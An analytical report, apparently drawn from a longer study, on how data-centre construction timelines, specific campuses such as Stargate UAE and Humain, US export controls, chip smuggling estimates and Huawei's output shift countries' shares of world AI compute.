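| Stage | How long it takes | What delays it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financing | Ten months from outline deal to first loans at Humain, the Saudi state's AI company | Too few customers under contract |
| Land | Weeks, where the government backs the project | Rarely a cause of delay |
| Power | About 5 years for a new solar, wind or battery plant, about 10 for a transmission line | Queues for grid connections and gas turbines |
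| Construction, up to first operation | Just over 1 year to about 3.6 years | Missing power or cooling equipment |
| Fit-out and networking, within construction | About 5 months after the roof is on | The same, and late chips |
| Growth to full size | One to two more years | Staggered buildings and chip deliveries |

Chips are the largest part of a campus's cost, and developers can leave funding them until last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a typical campus at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. A campus can therefore have land, buildings and a grid connection while two thirds of its cost is still unfunded. Lenders also want to see customers. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund requires a developer to have at least half of its capacity under contract or in advanced negotiation, according to Nexithon Technologies'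 newsletter article *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Land takes less time. Crews in Abu Dhabi started clearing the site on 9 June 2025, less than four weeks after the presidents' announcement.

Power takes the longest to secure. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* (neonvagabond.xyz), the source of the lead times in the table, reports that the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s and that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data-centre connections. A developer can put up a building in a year or two, so the sites that open first are mostly those that already have spare grid capacity or can generate their own electricity. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, uses both grid power and natural gas burned on site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

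The range for construction comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time for interior work, racks and the network that connects the chips. If satellite images show no cooling or power equipment by then, Epoch AI postpones its estimate. Its opening dates can therefore be wrong by months. Its power estimates rest partly on the cooling equipment visible from above. A site's true cooling capacity could in principle be twice or half the calculated figure, although the estimates were much closer in the cases Epoch AI could check.

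Chips then arrive in batches, building by building. Abilene had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of dated capacity steps, and about a million by late 2026. Its capacity has roughly doubled three times in about 14 months, with long flat stretches in between.

Governments that want a larger share of AI compute have to plan for the years between approving capacity and opening it, and for growth in the world total during that time. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario in which Europe triples its 5% share, assumes that most of the capacity approved in 2026 would open in 2030 or 2031. If the world total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 40 times larger at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026.

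### Campuses outside the United States and China

The five cases below are in different countries and at different stages. Capacities are in H100-equivalents unless the table gives megawatts.

| Campus or company | Planned | Running in late 2026 | Chip owner | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW, about 2 million | None confirmed; 200 MW due in December | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
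| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 1.9 or 3 GW by 2030 | Unclear, well under 467 MW in early 2026 | Mostly Humain | Humain, an unnamed US customer and others |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 490,000 by October 2026 | 473 MW | Not public | Not public |
| Sines, Portugal | 470,000 by September 2027 | 32,000 | Nscale | Microsoft |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | No further step listed | 84,000 | Oracle | Not public |

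Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the 5 GW campus. Khazna, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi company G42, is building it for OpenAI. *Stargate UAE progress* (The National, October 2025) reported that the first 200 MW would open in 2026 and the whole gigawatt within three years. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on Track for 2026 Launch* gave the third quarter of 2026 for the first 200 MW. After that quarter ended, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 26 October 2026) still described the 200 MW as expected during 2026.

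Epoch AI projects that the first phase will open in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. It lists no running capacity at the site, but its latest high-resolution image dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete and there was no clear sign of others. It estimated the December date by comparing the site with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which fell more than a year behind schedule and is now also due in December. If both open on time, the UAE's compute will jump twice in one month.

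Published figures for the project's chips and cost disagree by several times. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported about 100,000 chips for the data centre. According to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire text, 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would draw about 196 MW, so that number fits the 200 MW first phase, not the full gigawatt. The same text gives a cost of up to $10 billion for the gigawatt, while The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives $30 billion. Epoch AI's estimate is $37.9 billion, with $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. At current hardware prices, $10 billion would buy little more than the first phase.

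Plans for the other 4 GW have already changed. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in April. Sources told Reuters that Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites, while the first phase goes ahead with some added protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Separate sites would add as much to the country's installed compute as a single campus, but they might no longer count as one AI cluster.

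Humain's plans are larger and further from completion. The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up the company in May 2025, and the state oil company Aramco bought 49% of it in November 2026. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gives Humain's target as 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, while Nexithon Technologies puts the 2030 target at 3 GW. At the typical cost given by Epoch AI, even 1.9 GW would need about $84 billion. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash this year.

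Humain signed two loans for the project in November 2026. One provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines for as much as 1 GW, and the other provides up to $293 million for chips to fill about 25 MW. Hardware for 25 MW would cost about $750 million at Epoch AI's rate, so the second loan covers roughly 40% of it. Together, the loans are worth 56% of the outline agreement that the parties announced in January.

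Construction has started on a small part of the total. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that the two companies had begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast. Nebius, a cloud company, may take up to 50 MW there from late 2027. DataVolt hopes to shorten construction sharply (Martin, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, 2026). In October, Humain was still seeking a builder for another 100 MW in Riyadh, in a tender worth about $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). Its 6 GW campus had only reached the stage where a contractor helps plan the work (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

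Humain plans to add Nvidia hardware on a similar scale, up to 84 MW or about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest in 2027 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). An unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of it (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Humain still needs American export licences to get its chips. In November 2025, the US approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for Humain and G42 (Soliman, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Hancock reports that G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027 if it keeps its present structure, but that Saudi Arabia does not yet have the same status.

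Humain's operating capacity is hard to establish. Saudi data centres of every kind had 467 MW of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to Hancock. AI chips accounted for only part of that, and Humain's own chips for a smaller part.

The largest known AI campus outside the United States is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It reached 473 MW in autumn 2026 and was briefly fifth in the world by power on Epoch AI's list. Its compute rose from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, and Epoch AI expected another step, to about 490,000, in October. The list doesn't include the chips' owner or user, so analysts can count the campus toward Malaysia by location but can't assign it to any country by ownership.

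The data center in Sines, Portugal, opened in April 2026 with 32,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI projects that its next expansion, in September 2027, will multiply that by 15. Nscale's *AI Infrastructure* describes the site as designed for gigawatt-scale deployments. Its capacity could be counted as Portuguese, British or American, because the site is in Portugal, the British company Nscale owns the chips, and Microsoft uses them.

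### Stargate UAE in the share formula

The UAE's existing share is probably small enough to treat as zero, so a campus of size m would raise its share by m / (T + m), where T is the rest of the world's compute. T can be approximated by total chip sales, which Epoch AI estimates had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 50 million at the end of 2026 and 125 million at the end of 2027.

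| What one counts | Compute (million H100-equivalents) | World total without it (million) | UAE gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 5 GW campus, as if open now with 2026 chips | 6.3 | 50 | 11.2 |
| The 1 GW cluster, as if open now | 2.02 | 50 | 3.9 |
| The first 200 MW, in December 2026 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| What Epoch AI listed as running in late November 2026 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
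| The 1 GW cluster on its projected date, January 2028 | 2.02 | 125 | 1.6 |

The announced gigawatt would add 3.9 percentage points to the UAE's share of compute at today's global total, but it adds nothing if only operating capacity is counted. Even if every building opens on Epoch AI's schedule, the gain will be 1.6 points, because the rest of the world will have two and a half times as much compute by then. The 5 GW figure is the most misleading, because it would make the UAE one of the world's largest holders of compute even though officials are still choosing locations for four of the five gigawatts.

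These gains are more likely too high than too low. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that 12 million H100-equivalents made up about 27% of the world's AI compute in July 2026, which implies that the total was already 44 million. The total for December would be nearer 65 million, and the gains that measure the campus against today's total would shrink by 20–25%.

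The schedule also gives the UAE's share a sawtooth shape. The first 200 MW would be 0.5% of the world's compute in December 2026 but only 0.2% by the end of 2027. The full cluster would then raise the share to 1.6%, and without further purchases it would fall back to about 0.6% a year later. Comparing only December 2027 with January 2028 would show an eightfold rise.

A delay reduces a site's share of world compute, though newer chips make up for some of the loss. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site doubles every seven months in compute but every ten months in power, so compute per megawatt grows about 1.4-fold a year. A campus with a fixed power supply that opens a year late could therefore hold 1.4 times as much compute, but the world would have 2.5 times as much, so the campus's share would be about 57% of what it would have been on time. If the owner had already bought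 the chips, it would be 40%.

### Why one project moves the American share less

American campuses grow in even larger steps, but many companies are building them at the same time. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest in late 2026 have five different owners. The last column assumes a world total of 50 million H100-equivalents and an American share of 75%.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Fall in the American share without it |
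| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, the successor of xAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.8 points |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.5 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.4 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.4 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.4 |

An earlier version of the same list had Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The increase between versions, 363,000 H100-equivalents, is larger than the whole first phase of Stargate UAE. It raised the American share by less than 0.2 percentage points, but would have raised the share of a country with almost no compute by 0.7 points.

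When an American project loses its backer, another American company can take it over. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. Neither decision necessarily changed how much compute the US would host. The UAE has one national AI company and one large foreign customer for its main campus, so a similar withdrawal there could eliminate most of an increase in the country's compute.

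Announcements are misleading in the United States too. Apart from Abilene, all six American sites planned under OpenAI's Stargate programme were still at zero capacity when Epoch AI last checked them in early 2026. One of them, in Shackelford County, Texas, is projected to have 4.2 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, more than twice the full Stargate UAE. Epoch AI forecast in June that Prometheus would reach a million by October 2026, but later estimates put it at 770,000. Successes elsewhere roughly offset such misses. For example, Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, grew from 310,000 to 637,000 between May and the autumn.

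Epoch AI calculates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Quartz (2026) reported that five American campuses, each with a different operator, would pass one gigawatt during 2026. Even with this spending, a 75% share is hard to keep. If the world total grows from 50 million to 125 million H100-equivalents during 2027, the United States has to add about 56 million, or 28 times the full Stargate UAE.

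The steps are unlikely to shrink relative to the world's total compute. The record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, at least as fast as the total. The largest site should therefore keep its share of about 3%, or increase it, as long as developers can find enough power.

### What could smooth or sharpen the steps

When the grid connection arrives after the buildings, several finished halls can start work at once, and a year of construction shows up as one jump in capacity. Building the connection early allows smaller steps. Once Humain has power lines for 1 GW, for example, it can add 25 or 50 MW whenever a customer signs, so Saudi Arabia's share would rise more gradually. The risk is idle equipment if the customers don't come.

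Electricity also limits how many steps a country can take. IT Business Net estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE would use up to 2.1 terawatt-hours a year, against about 3 for all the country's data centres in 2025. At constant full load, the full 5 GW would use the equivalent of about 30% of national electricity demand, though *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts it at a quarter. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW of AI demand would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. These countries can host a few gigawatt campuses, and so make a few large jumps, but would struggle to keep adding them as fast as the world total grows.

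Chip shortages change national shares more slowly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips is straining the supply of advanced logic, memory and packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. A shortage slows the growth of the world total, so countries that already have chips lose share more slowly. If yearly growth fell from 2.5-fold to 2-fold, a campus that stayed the same size would take 12 months to lose half its share instead of nine. Countries still waiting for deliveries would be worse off, but any large campus that did get its chips would gain more share because the world total would be smaller.

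Investors matter more in the Gulf than in the United States because there are fewer of them. The five large American cloud companies were on course for their spending on construction and equipment to exceed what their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, yet Epoch AI concluded in a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Humain, however, has relied mostly on state money, and the Public Investment Fund now wants its companies to use less of it. Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centres and hopes to list its shares by 2029, and most of its construction is still ahead. Josh You of Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though probably not the worldwide expansion (Epoch AI).

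Cheap energy gives these projects only limited protection. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank study of 85 countries, estimates that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware is most of the cost and sells at world prices. A somewhat higher interest rate, or customers' doubts about a government, can cancel the advantage of cheap power. By this argument, a country's next campus depends mostly on whether lenders and foreign customers trust the country, and their trust can change faster than a power grid can.

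A sale can also change a country's share without causing delays. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, partly to secure its supply of advanced chips, according to Hancock. If the sale went through and G42 does own the chips in Abu Dhabi, the first 253,000 H100-equivalents would count as American by ownership but Emirati by location. OpenAI would still use them.

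## How export controls and chip supply shift national shares

G42 is looking for American shareholders partly because the US government decides which foreign companies may buy advanced AI chips. It does this through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before shipping certain goods to certain buyers. One such decision can change a large country's share of installed compute by several percentage points in a year, more than any single campus can.

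### Why one government can redirect the supply

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips behind the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. All but Huawei are American. These companies depend on even fewer manufacturers. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces and packages the advanced processors for the leading designers, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to chip components. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor, is scarce too. Outside China, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

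US export controls apply to most of this chain because they cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, can therefore stop a chip made in Taiwan from going to Malaysia.

A refused chip rarely goes to waste. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes TSMC and the main memory suppliers as severely oversubscribed for 2026, with some customers offering double the usual price. Chips that one country can't have go to another, usually the United States. Let T be the world's installed compute at the start of a year, Q the compute made during the year, and f the fraction of Q that a rule diverts away from one country. At the end of the year, that country's share is lower than it would have been by

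f × Q / (T + Q)

If the world total grows 2.5-fold in a year, chips added that year make up 60% of the new total, so diverting a tenth of them away from a country lowers its share by six percentage points. Colossus 2, the largest AI site in the world, accounts for about three percentage points.

Export controls leave a country the chips it already has, but they lower its share by limiting new supply while the world total grows. If that total grew 2.5-fold in a year, a country that started with 10% and received no new chips would drop to 4%.

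### China's access from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change | What it stopped or allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set performance limits | Stopped Nvidia's best chips, allowed modified ones |
| October 2023 | Lower limits | Stopped the modified chips; Nvidia sold the weaker H20 from early 2024 |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | Stopped legal purchases of foreign memory |
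| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Stopped the H20 until July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of the H200 | Allowed a much faster chip, on conditions |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms | Restricts renting chips abroad |

The 2022 rule did little to reduce China's supply of compute. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but did 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China were about 15% of Nvidia's sales while it could legally export them, from late 2022 to October 2023 and from about February 2024 to April 2025.

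The 2023 rules had a much larger effect, because the H20 did 8-bit arithmetic at only about 15% of the H100's speed. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents for it, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The smuggling cases in the same study give $25,000 for an H100 and about $17,700 per H100-equivalent for a mix that included newer chips. At those prices, $18 billion would have bought between 720,000 and a million H100-equivalents. Out of a world total of about 20 million at the end of 2025, the difference is 2.5 to 4 percentage points of share. (The H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests, so the practical loss was smaller.)

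The effect of the April 2025 ban on the H20 is harder to judge. H20 sales had been adding about 47,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. But by the Financial Times' count, smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling in those months therefore supplied almost as much compute as the H20 trade had, though some of it would have happened without the ban.

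Washington lifted its restriction on H20 chip exports to China in July. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would not otherwise restart rare-earth shipments. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, so sales did not resume.

Much the same happened with the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would approve sales to China, and a rule of 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists conditions including third-party testing in the United States and safeguards against remote access. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters must also show that the sales won't reduce the capacity available to American customers.

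Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China by the time the Institute for Progress wrote, enough to add about half a percentage point to China's share at the end of 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. The most permissive American decision in three years added less than a tenth of a point to China's share, partly because Beijing preferred its own suppliers. A forecast that assumed the American licence would lead to full delivery would have overstated the increase about sixfold.

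A gap also opened in the controls on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply any firm headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped most countries' purchases, and some sellers thought this also covered the older requirement. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies operating in countries like Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's newest chips this way. BIS (2026) restated the requirement in guidance on 31 May, but told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not shut down. Nobody has published a figure for the chips sold this way in the intervening year.

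### The rule of November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent it abroad. BIS said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on chip exports.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Moving chips to such a use later also requires a licence. Operators who already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

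"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in teraflop/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 runs at about 990 teraflop/s at 16 bits, which gives about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 0.6% of what a 100-megawatt building holds, and the rule counts linked data centres together. A lease large enough to train a competitive model would exceed the threshold many times over.

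The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), cites a press report that Nvidia had asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the Southeast Asian countries on this list. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects.

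Two weeks after the rule took effect, no one could have measured a change in installed compute. The expected effect on national shares depends on how chips are assigned to countries. If they are counted by user, China loses compute as soon as an operator ends a Chinese customer's lease, even if no chip moves. If they are counted by location, Malaysia keeps its chips, but its share falls for as long as deliveries are halted. If they are counted by owner, the exemption should raise the American share of any compute still built in Southeast Asia.

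### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Buyers can stock up if a government announces a rule long before it applies. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave exporters 120 days after publication to comply (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). In March 2025, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion, up 366% from March 2024 (Tom's Hardware). Many of those machines may have stayed in Malaysia, since the DayOne campus in Johor Bahru grew eightfold that year. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, which left buyers almost no time to stock up.

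Smuggling is the largest offsetting flow that anyone has tried to estimate in detail. The Epoch AI study starts with publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median guess is that a quarter of diversion is detected. A second calculation multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by how much each one sells. The first calculation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000. Blending them gives Epoch AI's overall median of 660,000.

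Two cases make up almost 90% of the documented total, so it would fall sharply if either proved wrong. In the larger case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia could not find all of Megaspeed's chips in an audit, but according to Grunewald, it later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the total falls by about 40%.

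The next table shows China's share at the low, median and high estimates. It assumes a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. It also assumes that China has 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, the figure that Epoch AI's comparison implies.

| Smuggled through 2025 | All compute in China | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 million | 6% |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7.5% |
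| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 14% |

(With the older world total of 15 million, each share is a third higher.)

Customs records give a partial check on smuggling estimates. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro price, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the median estimate. Smugglers' mark-ups would lower that number.

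Nanos and colleagues find that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Most of that gap is weak evidence of smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that passes legally through a third country also adds to the gap. The records also cover ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

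Nanos and colleagues conclude, partly from private data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, or one to two million H100-equivalents depending on the chips' age. This is well above Epoch AI's median estimate, but it covers nearly another year, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was already three times its estimate for 2024. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

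None of these estimates includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips never enter China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If Epoch AI's figures for the rest are right, Chinese companies rent roughly 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad. That is about 2% of the world total, and it is counted in the shares of Malaysia and its neighbours. I would treat this as an order of magnitude only, since it mixes estimates from different dates. The November rule could cut this rented supply faster than any other part of China's compute.

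### Huawei's output

Huawei supplies the largest part of China's domestic compute. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents expected from Nvidia, or about 6% at the extremes of the estimates. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is far slower. Its Ascend 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

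Memory is the main limit. About 750,000 of this year's chips use ordinary memory, which restricts them mostly to processing prompts, the first stage of answering a query. Another 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The remaining 510,000, a third of the total, need foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

The December 2024 export rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has had a delayed effect because Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before it began. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

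Domestic chips are far from enough to hold China's share steady. If the world total grows from 20 to 50 million H100-equivalents in 2026, China needs about 2.8 million more to keep its 9%. Huawei's chips and the licensed H200s supply about 0.9 million. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add roughly half a million, leaving China with 6–7% at the end of the year. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, would raise that share somewhat. Epoch AI estimated in October that China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, which suggests that the drop had not yet happened or that more chips are entering China than these figures include.

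### Licences for the Gulf

American export licences can multiply the share of a country that has almost no AI chips several times over. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are among the countries for which sellers need a licence, a requirement that the November rule restored in full. In November 2025 the US government approved 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each approval comes to about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the world's compute at the time.

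Because the factories are full, most of those chips would otherwise have gone to American customers. The two approvals together lower the American share by location by at most 0.9 percentage points, even though such a decision creates nearly all of another country's share.

An export licence sets only an upper limit on chip imports, and the imported chips make up a shrinking share of the world's frontier compute as newer ones are installed elsewhere. Gulf states therefore need repeated approvals to maintain their shares. If the United States let G42's exemption from licensing lapse in 2027 without granting new licences, the UAE's share would start to shrink as soon as the last chips delivered were running.

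The November rule also constrains the Gulf because it applies worldwide. An operator in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh that rents more than about 760 H100-equivalents to Chinese companies puts its own chip supply at risk. But Gulf operators may gain customers if non-Chinese tenants leave Malaysia for a country where the US is still approving shipments.

### Do controls lower China's share for good?

Defenders of the controls point to how far Huawei trails Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* cites an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's AI compute if it sold China no chips. Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China. Nvidia's output is 26 times Huawei's, which suggests that the estimate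 is at least reasonable, though smuggling would keep the real ratio lower.

When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, so it went back to Nvidia chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI blames buggy, poorly documented software for the difficulty of using Chinese chips, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

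The opposing argument is that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has warned that Huawei "has got China covered" if American companies can't sell there, as ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?* reports. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but Huawei's sales are consistent with it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites the Financial Times for AI chip revenue of $7.5 billion in 2025 and an expected $12 billion in 2026. The consultancy Futurum estimates that revenue grew almost 14-fold in nine quarters, from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In *Escape Velocity*, Futurum expects Chinese AI chips to become independent of foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. The two sets of revenue figures are hard to reconcile, because Futurum's figure for that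 one quarter is 63% of the Financial Times figure for the whole year.

Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's chips work, and each fault they find helps Huawei improve its software and its next chip design. Epoch AI takes this process seriously but calls it nascent.

China's share of the world's AI compute can fall even as Huawei's sales grow quickly. Huawei's chip output nearly doubles in 2026, while the world's AI compute grows about 2.5-fold. Huawei's sales growth shows that it is replacing Nvidia inside China, but it is a poor guide to China's share of the total. Huawei's revenue also can't be attributed to American rules alone, because Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and H200 pushed customers toward Huawei too.

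Whether export controls speed up or hold back China's chip supply depends on what they restrict. Limits on finished chips create demand for Huawei's products, while limits on memory and chipmaking machines cap how many it can make. Epoch AI expects SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, to stay at about half TSMC's transistor density through 2030 because it can't buy the most advanced machines. Blocking chips while selling the machines would probably speed up China's supply, but the current combination of controls has so far held it back.

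The forecast is much less certain after 2028. Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese memory makers raised their HBM capacity 18-fold by the end of that year. Epoch AI treats that increase as an optimistic case. Nvidia may be making close to 100 million a year by 2028, so China's share would still be small, but it would no longer depend on US government decisions.

### Which shifts the controls explain

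Of the shifts in national shares, export controls best explain China's fall from between a fifth and a third of the world's AI compute around 2022 to about a tenth now. The fall began after the first rules, and the H20 alone accounts for 2.5 to 4 percentage points of it. The controls also help explain why the average AI chip is slower in China than elsewhere, though 何 also cites the country's reliance on weaker chip models.

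Export controls probably caused only part of the fall in China's share. Chinese companies also had less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. American cloud companies would have outspent them with or without the controls. The controls did raise the American share somewhat, because chips that China was refused went to American buyers. That effect is limited to the few per cent of world supply that China would otherwise have bought.

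Export controls caused part of Malaysia's growth, because Chinese companies rent chips there. Pilz and colleagues' warning that a cluster's location need not show who uses it applies to these chips. How much of the growth the controls caused is unknown, because the tenants of Malaysia's biggest campus are not public.

Most of the other large shifts have different causes. China's rise in AI clusters between 2019 and 2022 and Fugaku's effect on the TOP500 both came before the chip rules. Britain, Germany and Japan lost their positions in AI compute without facing export controls. Chinese centres seem to have stopped submitting their largest machines to the TOP500 before the first chip rule, although an earlier trade blacklist may have influenced them. LineShine added about eleven percentage points to China's listed share while the controls were in force. The controls shaped the machine's design,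 but the jump came from a Chinese decision to build and report it.

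## Forecasting which countries can train frontier models

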